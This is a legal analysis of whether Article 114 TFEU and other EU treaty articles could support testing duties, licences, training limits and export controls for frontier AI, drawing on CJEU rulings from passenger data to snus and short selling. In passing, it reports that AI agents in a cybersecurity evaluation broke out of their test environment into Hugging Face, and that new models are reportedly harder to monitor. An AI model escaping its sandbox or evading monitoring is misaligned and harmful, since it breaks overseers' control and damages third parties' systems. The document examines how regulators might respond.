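After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying to or from its territory to give its customs service access to their booking records. EU data protection law restricted such transfers, so the airlines risked breaking either US or EU law. In 2004 the Commission decided that the customs service protected the data adequately, and the Council approved an agreement with the United States under the market article. The Council argued that without common terms, airlines could face different conditions in different member states, which would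 distort competition.

The European Parliament challenged both decisions, and the Court annulled them on 30 May 2006 (C-317/04 and C-318/04). It found that the airlines had collected the data to sell tickets, but that the transfer served public security and law enforcement. The data protection directive, itself a market law, excluded processing for those purposes, so the Commission could not use it to approve the transfer. Because the agreement concerned the same transfer, the Court concluded in a few lines that the market article could not support it either.

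In 2006 an EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications for between six months and two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The directive's stated purpose was to make the records available for investigating and prosecuting serious crime. Four governments, including Ireland's, had proposed such a measure in 2004 under the treaty rules on police and criminal justice, which then required unanimity. The EU instead adopted the directive under the treaty's internal market article by qualified majority, with Ireland and Slovakia voting against.

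Ireland sued, and the Court ruled against it on 10 February 2009 (C-301/06). The Court found that several member states already had retention laws, which differed substantially in what data companies had to keep and for how long. Storing the records was expensive for companies, and more states were likely to legislate, so the differences affected the market and would probably have grown.

The judges distinguished the passenger-data rulings by what each measure regulated. The retention directive specified what data companies in the internal market had to store. It did not harmonise the conditions under which police could obtain the records or how they could use them. The passenger-data decisions concerned a transfer of data to a public authority for security purposes, and airlines could carry passengers without that transfer.

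This distinction is weaker than it looks, because telephone companies didn't need two-year-old records to connect calls either. The EU made them keep the records so that the police could use them. The cases differ in whose conduct the binding articles governed, and in the second case there was also evidence that national laws had imposed different costs on competing companies.

On this approach, a duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities resembles data retention, because it applies to a company's own commercial activity and costs money. The duty to report serious incidents is slightly closer to the passenger-data cases, since the information goes to a public authority. But the AI Office uses those reports to supervise providers under the same Act, not to investigate crime. A law governing how police or intelligence services use developers' test results would be much harder to base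 on Article 114.

The Court expressly noted that Ireland had challenged only the directive's legal basis. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court declared the same directive invalid because it interfered disproportionately with privacy and data protection. A law on AI can likewise have the right legal basis and still be invalid on other grounds.

The Czech Republic brought the third dispute. A directive of 1991 had set minimum conditions for civilians to acquire and possess firearms, so that guns could move between member states without endangering public safety. After the terrorist attacks of 2015, the EU tightened the directive, partly by banning civilians from having certain semi-automatic weapons except in limited cases. The Czech government argued that the amendments were meant to fight crime and terrorism and removed no obstacle to trade.

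The Court rejected this on 3 December 2019 (C-482/17). When legislators have validly harmonised a field, they may adapt the law to new circumstances and knowledge, including new dangers. The judges therefore looked at the amended directive as a whole. Otherwise, they reasoned, the EU might be unable to add a safety rule by amending the directive, even though it could lawfully adopt the same text by repealing the directive and passing a new one.

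The ruling makes later additions to the AI Act easier to defend. Legislators could add a reporting duty after an accident without showing that the amendment by itself removes an obstacle to trade. But the ruling helps only if the original law was valid, and the validity of the duties on models is still untested.

### Hungary's action against the European Media Freedom Act

A pending case raises many of these questions about another recent law, the European Media Freedom Act. This April 2024 regulation requires member states to protect the independence of public broadcasters and the confidentiality of journalists' sources, sets rules on media ownership and state advertising, and creates a European Board for Media Services. It rests on Article 114, and most of it has applied since 8 August 2025. Wójcik (2025), in *The European Media Freedom Act*, describes it as the culmination of the EU's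 shift towards protecting media freedom and pluralism as ends in themselves.

Hungary asked the Court to annul the regulation on 10 July 2024. The notice of the action, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), summarises ten pleas, or grounds of challenge. The plea on legal basis contains several separate arguments:

- The regulation does not govern the economic side of the media. It concerns culture, where the EU may not harmonise national laws.
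- Its main aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law through media freedom, and Article 114 is not a basis for that.
- Even if its main aim were the market, the regulation does not show which obstacles it removes, and differences between national laws are not enough.
- Some provisions concern criminal matters and national security, on which the EU has no ordinary legislative power that could support them.

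In two further pleas, Hungary challenges the whole regulation for breaching subsidiarity and proportionality and for vague drafting. The other seven pleas each concern a particular part, such as the provisions on public broadcasters, regulators' independence or state advertising. Hungary asks the Court to annul those parts if it does not annul the whole regulation. It also objects to the choice of a regulation, which applies directly, over a directive, which would have left national parliaments more discretion.

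The defendants are the Parliament and the Council, whose written defences are not public. The best available guide to their case is the advice the Council's lawyers gave during the negotiations in April 2023. According to Agence Europe's *Legal basis of Media Freedom Act is appropriate*, the lawyers considered Article 114 justified, provided that the text specified how certain provisions, including those on public media and media concentration, would improve the functioning of the market. The final recitals try to do this by presenting political interference in public broadcasting as a threat to both freedom of expression and fair competition, as Wójcik shows.

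The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based network of 24 national organisations, sets out a fuller defence in *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026). The brief is unofficial because the Court's rules don't allow such groups to intervene. It argues that government interference drove foreign media companies out of some national markets, and that outlets without state support cannot compete fairly with those that receive it. It also treats independence as part of a media service's quality, much as safety is part of a toy's, which would make the protection of democracy incidental to a market law.

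The argument about state advertising is persuasive, because public money paid to friendly outlets obviously distorts competition. The brief's broader claim, that democracy is a precondition for a free market, would justify too much. Courts, schools and elections also support markets, and if supporting markets were enough, Article 114 would become the general power that the Court rejected in 2000. Hungary therefore probably has its best chance against individual provisions whose effect on trade is less direct, such as those on how states appoint the heads of public broadcasters.

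Hungary also has an argument from *Tobacco Advertising I*, because the media regulation, like the 1998 tobacco directive, lets member states adopt stricter rules. But the regulation allows stricter rules only if they comply with EU law and do not hinder the free movement of media services, a condition the directive lacked.

According to Wójcik, the governments of Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Poland worried before the regulation passed that it would centralise media oversight at EU level. None of the other five governments appears to have backed Hungary's lawsuit, since Liberties' *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges* calls Hungary's position one "to which no other EU country has subscribed".

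As of December 2026, no Advocate General's opinion, judgment or withdrawal in the case is known. On 27 January 2026, Liberties described it as pending. *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services* (Cole, 2026), written for a conference on 7–8 May, lists it without reporting a ruling or opinion.

Hungary may drop the case. Viktor Orbán, whose government brought it, lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar became prime minister in May, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary urges EU parliament to drop lawsuit over funds release*. Világgazdaság's *Kiderült* (2026), which relies on Russian news outlets citing court documents, reports that in November the new government withdrew two of its predecessor's other actions, both against the use of EU-managed funds for military aid to Ukraine. If Hungary withdrew the media case too, the Court would normally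 remove it from the register without deciding whether Article 114 can support a law so openly concerned with democratic values.

### Is the test only a matter of drafting?

Some scholars think the Court has stopped enforcing the limits it announced in 2000. Weatherill, in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011), argued that the case law had become a "drafting guide". Legislators learn from the judgments which words to use and put likely obstacles and distortions into the recitals, and the Court then finds the market aim it was looking for. The critics' best evidence is that the Court is not known to have annulled another general law since 2000 for failing the test in *Tobacco Advertising I*. In their 2023 advice on the media regulation, the Council's lawyers made their approval depend on a better explanation in the text, which also fits the critics'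 account.

Wójcik also notes, though not as an objection, that legislators have based recent digital laws on Article 114 for procedural, practical and political reasons, because it lets the EU extend its reach without amending the treaties. A treaty amendment needs the agreement of every member state, so a lenient reading of Article 114 changes who must consent to a wider EU role, which is why the complaint about "competence creep" has force.

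Other scholars answer that a public interest may properly be decisive once a law meets the market conditions. De Witte's *A competence to protect* (2012) defends this view, arguing that internal market legislation has always pursued other aims alongside trade. When the EU replaces 27 national safety rules with one, it has to decide how safe the product must be, and a rule that set no safety standard would simply be deregulation. Article 114's requirement of a high level of protection supports his view. The Court also examines what a measure does rather than what each government hoped to gain from it, even if the measure's supporters voted for it mainly to protect health.

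The two positions are compatible in principle. Weatherill objects to how little proof the Court demands that an obstacle exists or is likely, while De Witte discusses what legislators may do once they have supplied that proof. The tobacco cases also show that the test can change the substance of a law as well as its recitals. Germany's first victory led the EU to drop its ban on posters and cinema advertising and to guarantee free movement for compliant products. *Vodafone* is more troubling, because the Court allowed the EU to impose price caps when most member states had none to replace.

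For testing and reporting duties on frontier AI developers, the dispute is therefore mainly about the evidence that national laws would have diverged. During the final negotiations on the AI Act in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules on foundation models and favoured codes of conduct. A developer could cite this to argue that conflicting national laws were unlikely. The EU institutions could reply that laws can diverge when only some states legislate, and that two national laws and a draft were enough in *Spain v Council*. They would still need to show that some member states would probably have imposed their own duties. A court as lenient as the one in *Vodafone* would probably accept that, given how quickly public concern about AI was growing in 2023. A court that took the warning of 2000 literally could ask which states would have legislated and what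 evidence supports that.

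## Could that power support licences, training limits or bans?

The Court of Justice has accepted both a licensing scheme and a ban under Article 114 and its predecessors, even though such rules can keep products off the market. It has also accepted an EU agency that gives advice and an EU authority that can forbid financial transactions. The United Kingdom, then a member state, challenged the licensing scheme and the powers of both bodies, and lost each time.

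### A ban that counted as a market rule

Snus is finely ground tobacco that users place between the gum and the lip. The EU banned its sale in 1992 and repeated the ban in a 2001 directive on tobacco products. Sweden obtained an exemption when it joined the EU, but had to keep snus out of other member states. Swedish Match challenged the ban in an English court. Arnold André, a German company that sold snus imported from Swedish Match, brought a similar case in Minden after the district authorities ordered a recall. Both courts referred the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the ban on 14 December 2004.

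The Court of Justice's *Arnold André GmbH & Co. KG v Landrat des Kreises Herford* (2004) explains why the market article could support a ban. When the EU first acted, two member states had already banned the tobacco products at issue and a third had passed a ban not yet in force. Tobacco products cross borders in large quantities, so the national bans obstructed trade, and growing public awareness of the health risks made more bans likely. The EU could respond by requiring every state to admit the product, attaching conditions, or "provisionally or definitively prohibiting" its marketing.

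A rule that ends trade in one product can improve the market when it is part of a law that protects trade in others. The ban was one article of a directive that also stopped member states from citing its requirements to restrict tobacco products that complied with them. An AI law would have the same structure if it banned one class of models and guaranteed free movement for the rest.

The Court allows legislators broad discretion in complex political and scientific matters and finds a measure disproportionate only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". Arnold André argued that by 2001 scientists disputed the link between snus and mouth cancer. The judges replied that the controversy was still open, so legislators could keep the ban. In *Swedish Match AB and Swedish Match UK Ltd v Secretary of State* (2004), the Court of Justice also rejected the milder alternatives of technical standards, warning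 labels and limits on sales to minors, because they would have let a harmful product gain a place in the market. The judges accepted that the ban restricted the freedom to pursue an occupation, but did not find the restriction disproportionate. The Court upheld the ban again in 2018, this time also rejecting arguments based on subsidiarity and the Charter, as Delhomme explains in *The Ban on Tobacco for Oral Use Upheld by the Court*.

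These rulings strengthen the case for EU action on AI before scientists agree about the danger. They offer less support for a total ban, because the Court regarded snus as harmful "in any event", whereas the same AI model can help both hackers and the engineers defending networks against them.

### Permission before sale

Smoke flavourings, made from condensed wood smoke, give food a smoked taste. Under a 2003 regulation, companies may sell them only if the EU has approved the substances they come from. A manufacturer applies through a national authority, the European Food Safety Authority gives an opinion within six months, and the Commission drafts a decision within another three months. Approval lasts ten years and applies in every member state.

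The United Kingdom objected that the market article lets the EU harmonise national laws but not create an EU procedure that no single state could have set up. It added that nobody could tell from the regulation which flavourings were legal. It argued that the EU had to use its reserve power, now Article 352 TFEU, which requires unanimity.

The Court of Justice's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2005) rejects this argument and sets two conditions for such a scheme:

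1. The law itself must settle the essential elements of the common rule.
2. The procedure must lead to harmonisation. The law must lay down how the authorities decide at each stage and define the Commission's powers precisely.

The regulation met the first condition because applicants had to show that their product posed no risk to health and did not mislead consumers, and because the regulation set detailed production rules, including for the treatment of the wood and the maximum temperature. It met the second because the authorities had to apply those criteria and this produced a single EU list.

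A licence for AI models could follow the same design, but legislators would find it difficult to satisfy the first condition, because no test for whether a model might escape human control is as settled as the methods toxicologists use to test a flavouring. A law that told the Commission to license "safe" models and left everything else open would invite the challenge that the United Kingdom lost. Legislators would need to specify which dangerous capabilities count, what evidence a developer must submit, and a deadline for the Commission's decision.

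### Who may hold the power

The EU might prefer to give licensing to a specialised agency. In 2004 it created the European Network and Information Security Agency (ENISA), initially for five years, to collect information on cyber risks, advise public authorities and promote cooperation. In 2006 the Court of Justice upheld the use of the market article to create ENISA, because the agency's tasks were closely linked to existing EU directives on electronic communications. The judges noted that the technology was complex and "developing rapidly", so national authorities could be expected to apply the directives differently.

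An EU institute that tested models to support the AI Act could rely on the same reasoning. But ENISA could only advise, so the ruling does not show that an agency may refuse a licence.

A 2012 regulation gives the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) stronger powers. ESMA can restrict or prohibit short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own, hoping to profit if the price falls. The United Kingdom argued that the regulation gave ESMA too much political discretion and that the market article could not support decisions aimed at individual firms.

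Its argument about discretion relied on *Meroni* (1958). In that case the Court held that the authority running the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, could not give outside bodies wide discretion. It could delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use a court could review.

The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld ESMA's emergency power on 22 January 2014 (C-270/12). Its press release, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency* (2014), lists the limits that made the power lawful. ESMA may act only against a threat to financial markets or the stability of the EU's financial system, and only if the threat has cross-border implications and national authorities have failed to deal with it. It must consult other bodies, notify national authorities, weigh the harm to markets and review its measures at least every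 three months.

The judges also accepted that the EU may sometimes need to take decisions about particular products or firms. They reasoned that common general rules alone may not keep a market unified, so Article 114 can also cover "individual measures" (European Law Blog, *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?*, 2014).

Advocate General Jääskinen had advised the opposite. He thought that ESMA's power replaced national decisions with an EU decision, which is not harmonisation, and that it needed Article 352, which requires unanimity (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Jääskinen considers that Article 28 of the Short Selling Regulation*, 2013). The judges disagreed, but described the power as a last resort for very specific circumstances. An agency with general discretion to decide which AI models may exist would be far from that description.

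*Meroni* would limit a separate licensing agency but would not directly limit the AI Office, because the Office is part of the Commission. The simplest design would therefore let an agency test the models and leave the final decision to the Commission, as with smoke flavourings.

### What the AI Act reaches now

The AI Act requires no licence. A developer assesses its own model, documents the result and may then release it. The Commission can intervene afterwards, mainly under four articles.

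| Power | What the Commission may do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from the provider | To check whether the provider complies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or appoint experts, with access through an interface or to the source code | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Request compliance, risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | Where necessary and appropriate; to order risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
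| Fines (Article 101) | Fine the provider | For a deliberate or negligent breach, including a refusal to give information or access or to carry out a requested measure |

The power in Article 93 is stronger than the word "request" suggests, because a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects only its availability on the market, and doesn't stop a company from training a model or running it internally.

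Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

Recital 97 says the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model internally, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. These two statements are hard to reconcile for a powerful model that a company uses only for its own research, and a recital cannot override the articles in any case.

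In July 2025 guidelines, the Commission read the duties broadly, taking the view that a model's life begins with its main training run and that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. The Act partly supports this reading. It lists development among the sources of systemic risk that providers must assess, and it requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which they may learn before training ends.

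The broad reading works well for a model that a company later sells, because the Commission can then examine how the company managed risks during training. It is much harder to defend for a model that never reaches the market, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) would mean little if the duties applied to every large model from the first day of training, whatever its developer planned to do with it.

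### The dispute over incidents in testing

This question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that the AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release, so it may not apply to incidents in controlled test environments. The Act does cover real-world testing, but that may not include an agent escaping its test environment, because the provision concerns planned tests outside the laboratory.

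*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has nevertheless asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the companies have since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions do not commit it to the view that the Act covers unreleased models, because both companies sell other models in the EU and an incident in testing can show how well a company controls the risks of those too.

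Three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, have urged the EU in an open letter to go further if necessary, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Uuk notes that they complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission was still gathering information on 24 November 2026, the date of its latest known step. It is not known to have fined a provider or restricted a model over these incidents.

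Commission President Ursula von der Leyen addressed the pace of AI development in her annual speech to the European Parliament on 16 September. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) quotes her promise to discuss with developers "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she also announced work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating and verifying models. She did not announce a licence or a training limit, and the Commission is not known to have proposed either since.

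Huijts points out that a voluntary agreement between competitors to slow AI development could breach Article 101 TFEU, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The risk is greater if the agreement keeps new companies out. He considers carefully structured talks on common safety standards easier to defend. A binding EU law would largely avoid the problem, because companies that merely obey a law are not colluding, but it would need a legal basis.

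### A licence to sell a model

Suppose the EU required developers to get a licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations before releasing it or selling access to it in the EU. The Commission would grant the licence if the developer met safety criteria written into the law, and the licence would be valid in all 27 member states.

A licence would have a strong link to the market, because one EU approval would replace up to 27 national ones, as with smoke flavourings, and licensed models could circulate freely. An opponent could argue that developers already sell their models across the EU under the AI Act, so a licence would add an obstacle and remove none. But the Court judged the firearms amendments together with the directive they amended, and it would probably treat a licence added to the AI Act the same way.

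Evidence of diverging national laws is the weaker part of the case. The EU's 1992 snus ban followed two national bans and the adoption of a third, whereas no member state is known to license frontier models. The EU's lawyers could answer that states have little reason to prepare such laws while the AI Act already governs the subject. The snus rulings support this answer, because the Court accepted that the conditions for EU action existed in 2001 even though the 1992 ban had made separate national bans unnecessary. But real national bans had existed before the EU first acted on snus. For AI, the EU would need at least draft laws, parliamentary resolutions or statements by national regulators showing that some states would probably have required permission.

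A developer would argue that a licence is disproportionate because the Commission can already evaluate a model and have it withdrawn, which burdens only models that turn out to be dangerous. It could add that the nine months allowed for the opinion and draft decision on a smoke flavouring would be a very long delay in this industry. Supporters would reply that withdrawal comes too late for some models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and no recall can retrieve them all. This argument resembles the Court's reason for rejecting warning labels on snus. The licence would be easier to defend with short deadlines and a high threshold.

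Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, and Article 13 protects scientific research. A sales licence mainly restricts business, and the Court accepted a complete sales ban in *Swedish Match*. Researchers could still train and study models without permission, but they could not publish the weights of a very large model. Academics who rely on open models would have a serious argument that this restricts research too.

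On balance, Article 114 could probably support a sales licence, if legislators gathered the evidence and wrote the criteria into the law.

### A licence to train a model

Suppose the EU required permission for every training run above 10^25 operations on its territory, whether or not the developer planned to sell the model. This would cover companies' internal research models and public universities' experiments as well as commercial products.

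Supporters could rely on *Titanium Dioxide*, since it would distort competition between developers if France required costly checks before training and Spain did not. The Court has also accepted that a market law may cover some situations with no cross-border element. The smoke flavourings regulation governed how companies made the product as well as what they sold.

The best precedent is a 2010 directive on the use of animals in research, which rests on Article 114 and requires researchers to obtain approval for their projects even if nobody will sell the result. Legislators argued that differing national rules could hinder trade in products whose development involves animal experiments. The Court does not appear to have ruled on whether Article 114 was the right legal basis, so the directive is better evidence of what legislators have been willing to do than of what judges would accept.

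Opponents would point out that the Court's rulings on snus, flavourings and short selling all concerned things that people buy and sell. A model that never leaves a laboratory does not compete with anything or face obstacles at a border. If the possibility of a future product were enough, Article 114 could cover almost all research, which is close to the general power that the Court rejected in *Tobacco Advertising I*. The passenger-data rulings are a further difficulty, because a licence meant mainly to prevent cyberattacks or a loss of control, regardless of the model's commercial use, would look like a security measure.

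There is also less evidence that national laws diverge. No member state is known to license training runs, and governments that want to attract data centres have a reason not to start. A serious accident could quickly change this, but EU legislators could not rely on that possibility alone.

Proportionality can be argued both for and against controls on training. The Hugging Face incident suggests that some dangers arise before release, when a sales licence would offer no protection. But a threshold based only on compute would cover large models that pose little danger, such as one trained to forecast the weather. Developers could also move training runs outside the EU, and a measure that only relocates the risk may not be suitable to achieve its aim. Legislators could partly meet these objections by exempting low-risk runs and granting quick approval to developers with good security.

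A training licence would also restrict research more directly, because scientists would need permission before beginning an experiment. EU law can require this, as the animal research directive does. Judges would still want clear criteria, fast decisions and a right of appeal, especially for universities. In 2020 the Court enforced Article 13, finding that Hungary had breached academic freedom by restricting foreign universities.

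The Court would be more likely to accept a training licence that applied only to models meant for sale or used to provide services. A licence required for every large training run would be at serious risk of annulment. The Court might not strike out only the part covering non-commercial models and keep the rest, since it refused to rewrite the 1998 tobacco advertising directive in that way.

A training limit would face the same objections more strongly, because developers could not satisfy it by proving their models safe. It would be more likely to survive if it were temporary and regularly reviewed, two features that helped ESMA's power survive. A ban on *selling* models above a certain capability would be more like the ban on snus, so it would be easier to base on Article 114.

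### When the developer is outside the EU

Most leading developers are based outside Europe, as sceptics of von der Leyen's plans noted in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). A sales licence could still cover them, just as the AI Act already applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. If an American developer refused to apply for a licence, the EU could prohibit it from offering the model to European customers, even if it had no European assets from which to collect a fine.

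Whether a company needed a training licence would depend on where the computers are. An American company training a model in a Finnish data centre would need one, while a French company renting computers in Texas would not. This would put European data centres at a disadvantage and leave most frontier training unaffected.

The EU could regulate some foreign training indirectly by making safe training a condition of the sales licence. For example, a developer that trained a model in Texas would have to show that it had tested and secured the model during training before it could sell it in Europe. The Court accepted a comparable rule for cosmetics in 2016. It held that the EU's ban on selling products tested on animals could cover ingredients tested outside the EU, if a company relied on the results to prove the ingredients were safe for the European market.

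That approach works only if the developer wants to sell the model in Europe. If a company trains a model in the United States and uses it only there, neither licence applies, even if the model's agents break into computers in Europe.

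## Which other treaty articles could support rules on frontier AI?

Article 114 is weakest as a legal basis for rules on models that never reach the market. Several other treaty articles either do not depend on a market or apply to trade across the EU's borders, but each covers only part of what a frontier developer does.

| TFEU article | What it allows | Can it harmonise national laws? | Which measures could it carry? |
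|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Rules on personal data | Yes | Testing duties and stop orders, but only to protect personal data |
| 83 | Minimum rules on serious crimes and penalties | Partly, by directive | Criminal penalties |
| 207 | Rules on trade with non-EU countries | Yes, unless another article excludes it | A licence to export |
| 191–193 | Environmental protection | Yes, but states may be stricter | Reporting duties and limits on data centres' use of resources |
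| 173 | Support for industry | No | None, except as conditions of support |
| 179–188 | Research programmes and joint undertakings | Not in a way that displaces national powers | None, except as conditions of funding |
| 168 | Public health | Only for a few subjects, such as medicines and medical devices | Testing duties for medical uses |

### Personal data

Article 16 lets the EU regulate the processing and free movement of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is based on this article and applies directly in every member state. It already covers model training if the training data include information about identifiable people. The developer needs a lawful ground for using the data and must assess high-risk processing in advance. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the regulator before processing the data.

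Regulators can also stop companies from processing personal data. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about a month. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, in which the national regulators sit, advised that a regulator may even order a developer to erase a model built with unlawfully processed data, which is close to an emergency order.

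Article 16 can support rules only on dangers that concern personal data. A model trained on virus genomes might help someone make a weapon even if it contained no facts about living people. The EU also could not base a general duty to test for hacking skills on Article 16 merely because most training data include some names and addresses. The Court looks at the main aim of a law, and the main aim of that duty would not be data protection.

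### Criminal penalties

Article 83 lets the EU set minimum rules on what counts as a crime and the penalties for it. The EU can do this only by directive, so national parliaments write the offences into their own criminal codes and may set stricter rules. National prosecutors bring the cases.

The article offers two routes. Article 83(1) lists ten areas of serious cross-border crime, including terrorism, illicit arms trafficking and computer crime. The Council can add to the list with the Parliament's consent, as it did in 2022 for breaches of EU sanctions. A 2013 directive on computer crime requires states to punish people who break into information systems, but only if they act intentionally, so it would be hard to apply to a developer whose AI agents attacked another company's computers without anyone at the developer intending it.

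Article 83(2) is a better basis for criminal rules on AI developers. It lets the EU require criminal penalties in any area it has already harmonised, if common criminal rules are "essential" to make the policy work. The EU used it in 2014 for insider dealing and market manipulation, requiring maximum prison terms of at least four years for serious cases. A similar directive could make it a crime for managers to hide dangerous test results from the AI Office or to release a model the Commission had ordered them to withhold.

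Legislators would have to show why the AI Act's fines are not enough. They could argue that a very rich company may treat a fine as a cost, but that a manager would have to serve a prison sentence personally. They would have little enforcement experience to cite, because the Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August 2026.

Criminal penalties under Article 83(2) also depend on the law they enforce. If the Court decided that Article 114 could not support a duty on developers, a directive punishing breaches of that duty would lose its basis. The directive would not cover the whole EU, since Denmark does not take part in such measures and Ireland may choose whether to join. Ireland's choice would matter because OpenAI and Anthropic have European subsidiaries there.

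### Trade and export licences

Article 207 covers the common commercial policy, which includes exports, imports, trade in services and foreign direct investment. The Court asks whether a measure relates specifically to trade with non-EU countries, meaning that it is essentially intended to promote, facilitate or govern that trade and has direct and immediate effects on it.

A measure can fall under Article 207, which covers trade policy, even if its aim is security. In *Werner* (1995), the German authorities refused on security grounds to let a German company export an industrial oven to Libya. The Court held that an export restriction remains a trade measure even if a government adopts it for foreign policy or security reasons. This makes Article 207 a firmer basis than Article 114 for a rule openly meant to keep a dangerous technology from those who would misuse it. But the rule has to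 concern trade, and Article 207(6) prevents the EU from using trade policy to harmonise national laws where another treaty article forbids harmonisation.

The EU's main export law of this kind is the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter needs a licence from national authorities to send a listed item out of the EU. The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026) values the trade authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion, about 3% of the EU's goods exports. Authorities refused 487 applications, worth €0.2 billion. They therefore use the system mostly to check who buys the goods and rarely to block exports.

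#### How an item gets on the list

Annex I of the regulation contains the common list. The European Commission's *The delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026) describes how the Commission updates it without a new law:

1. Governments agree on new controls in international groups, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology.
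2. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act, which is a measure that amends the less essential parts of a law.
3. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object. If neither does, the new list takes effect.

The Commission amended the list in this way six times between September 2021 and December 2025. Its power to do so ran for five years, until September 2026. In July it called for a tacit extension, and neither the Parliament nor the Council is known to have objected.

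Since 2022 the first step has often failed, because the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* explains that Russia has vetoed updates, and that France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden responded with national lists. These lists differed, so an exporter might need a licence in one member state but not in a neighbouring one.

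The Commission got round the veto in its 2025 update. According to the European Commission (2025), the member states told it on 23 May that they had all committed themselves, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, to control additional items, which it then added to Annex I. Under the regulation, the Commission must follow commitments that states have accepted as members of the international groups. An exporter who was refused a licence could argue that a commitment made without the rest of the group does not qualify. The Commission can answer that the regulation refers to commitments accepted by member states, not by Russia. No court is known to have ruled on the point.

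#### Are chips, model weights or remote access covered?

**Chips** are covered if their performance or design matches an entry in Annex I. An update in force since 15 November 2025 added controls on semiconductors and advanced computing, as Agence Europe's *EU updates its list of dual-use items subject to export controls* (2025) reports. The EU has more influence over the machines that make chips than over chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. The Netherlands introduced its own export licence requirement for some of ASML's older models in 2023, before the EU as a whole acted.

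No entry in Annex I is known to name **model weights**. If the EU added one, the regulation could cover weights transferred as files, because it treats sending software or technology abroad electronically, or making it available for download, as an export. However, Annex I generally exempts software and technology in the public domain, so an entry on weights might not affect models that developers publish openly.

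A separate rule lets a national authority require a licence for an unlisted item if it informs the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The authority could probably use this power to stop a company from sending the weights of a powerful model to a foreign weapons programme, but it would have to know about the transfer beforehand, which is much less likely with a file than with a shipment. States may also control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) publishes these national measures.

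**Remote access** largely falls outside the regulation. A foreign company that rents computing time in a Finnish data centre to train a model receives no chips and may use its own software. Someone abroad who uses a European model over the internet receives its answers but not its weights. The regulation also restricts technical assistance, but only for listed items and only where there is a link to the weapons or military uses just described. The EU is not known to require a licence for renting out computing power as such.

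The Commission cannot fill these gaps with a delegated act alone, because such an act depends on commitments from the member states. The EU could instead amend the regulation under Article 207. In July 2026 the Commission began consulting on whether the regulation is still fit for purpose, with responses due by 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Commission is not known to have made a proposal by December.

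An export licence would do little about a dangerous model that a company trains and sells inside the EU, so it would work best alongside a rule on sales within the EU. The EU's 2024 ban on products made with forced labour rests on both Article 114 and Article 207, and covers sales within the EU, imports and exports. A licence for frontier models could rest on the same two articles, so that a European developer could not avoid a sales ban at home by exporting its weights.

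### Who may buy a frontier developer

From January 2028, EU law will require prior permission for the sale of a frontier developer to a foreign owner. Governments screen foreign investments to find out whether a buyer might threaten security or public order. *Regulation (EU) 2019/452* (2019) set up a common framework for this screening and cited only Article 207(2) as its legal basis, but it did not oblige member states to screen.

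A dispute over a Hungarian quarry showed the weakness of that basis. In 2021 Hungary's government blocked Xella Magyarország, a Hungarian company, from buying the Hungarian company that owned the quarry. The buyer belonged indirectly to a company registered in Bermuda (Milek, 2023, *FDI Screening Regulation*). Advocate General Ćapeta considered this a foreign investment covered by the 2019 regulation. In July 2023 the Court disagreed, holding that the regulation did not cover a purchase by a company established in the EU unless the structure was an artificial device to avoid screening. It also found that Hungary had breached the freedom of establishment, because a secure local supply of gravel and sand was not a serious enough interest to justify blocking the sale.

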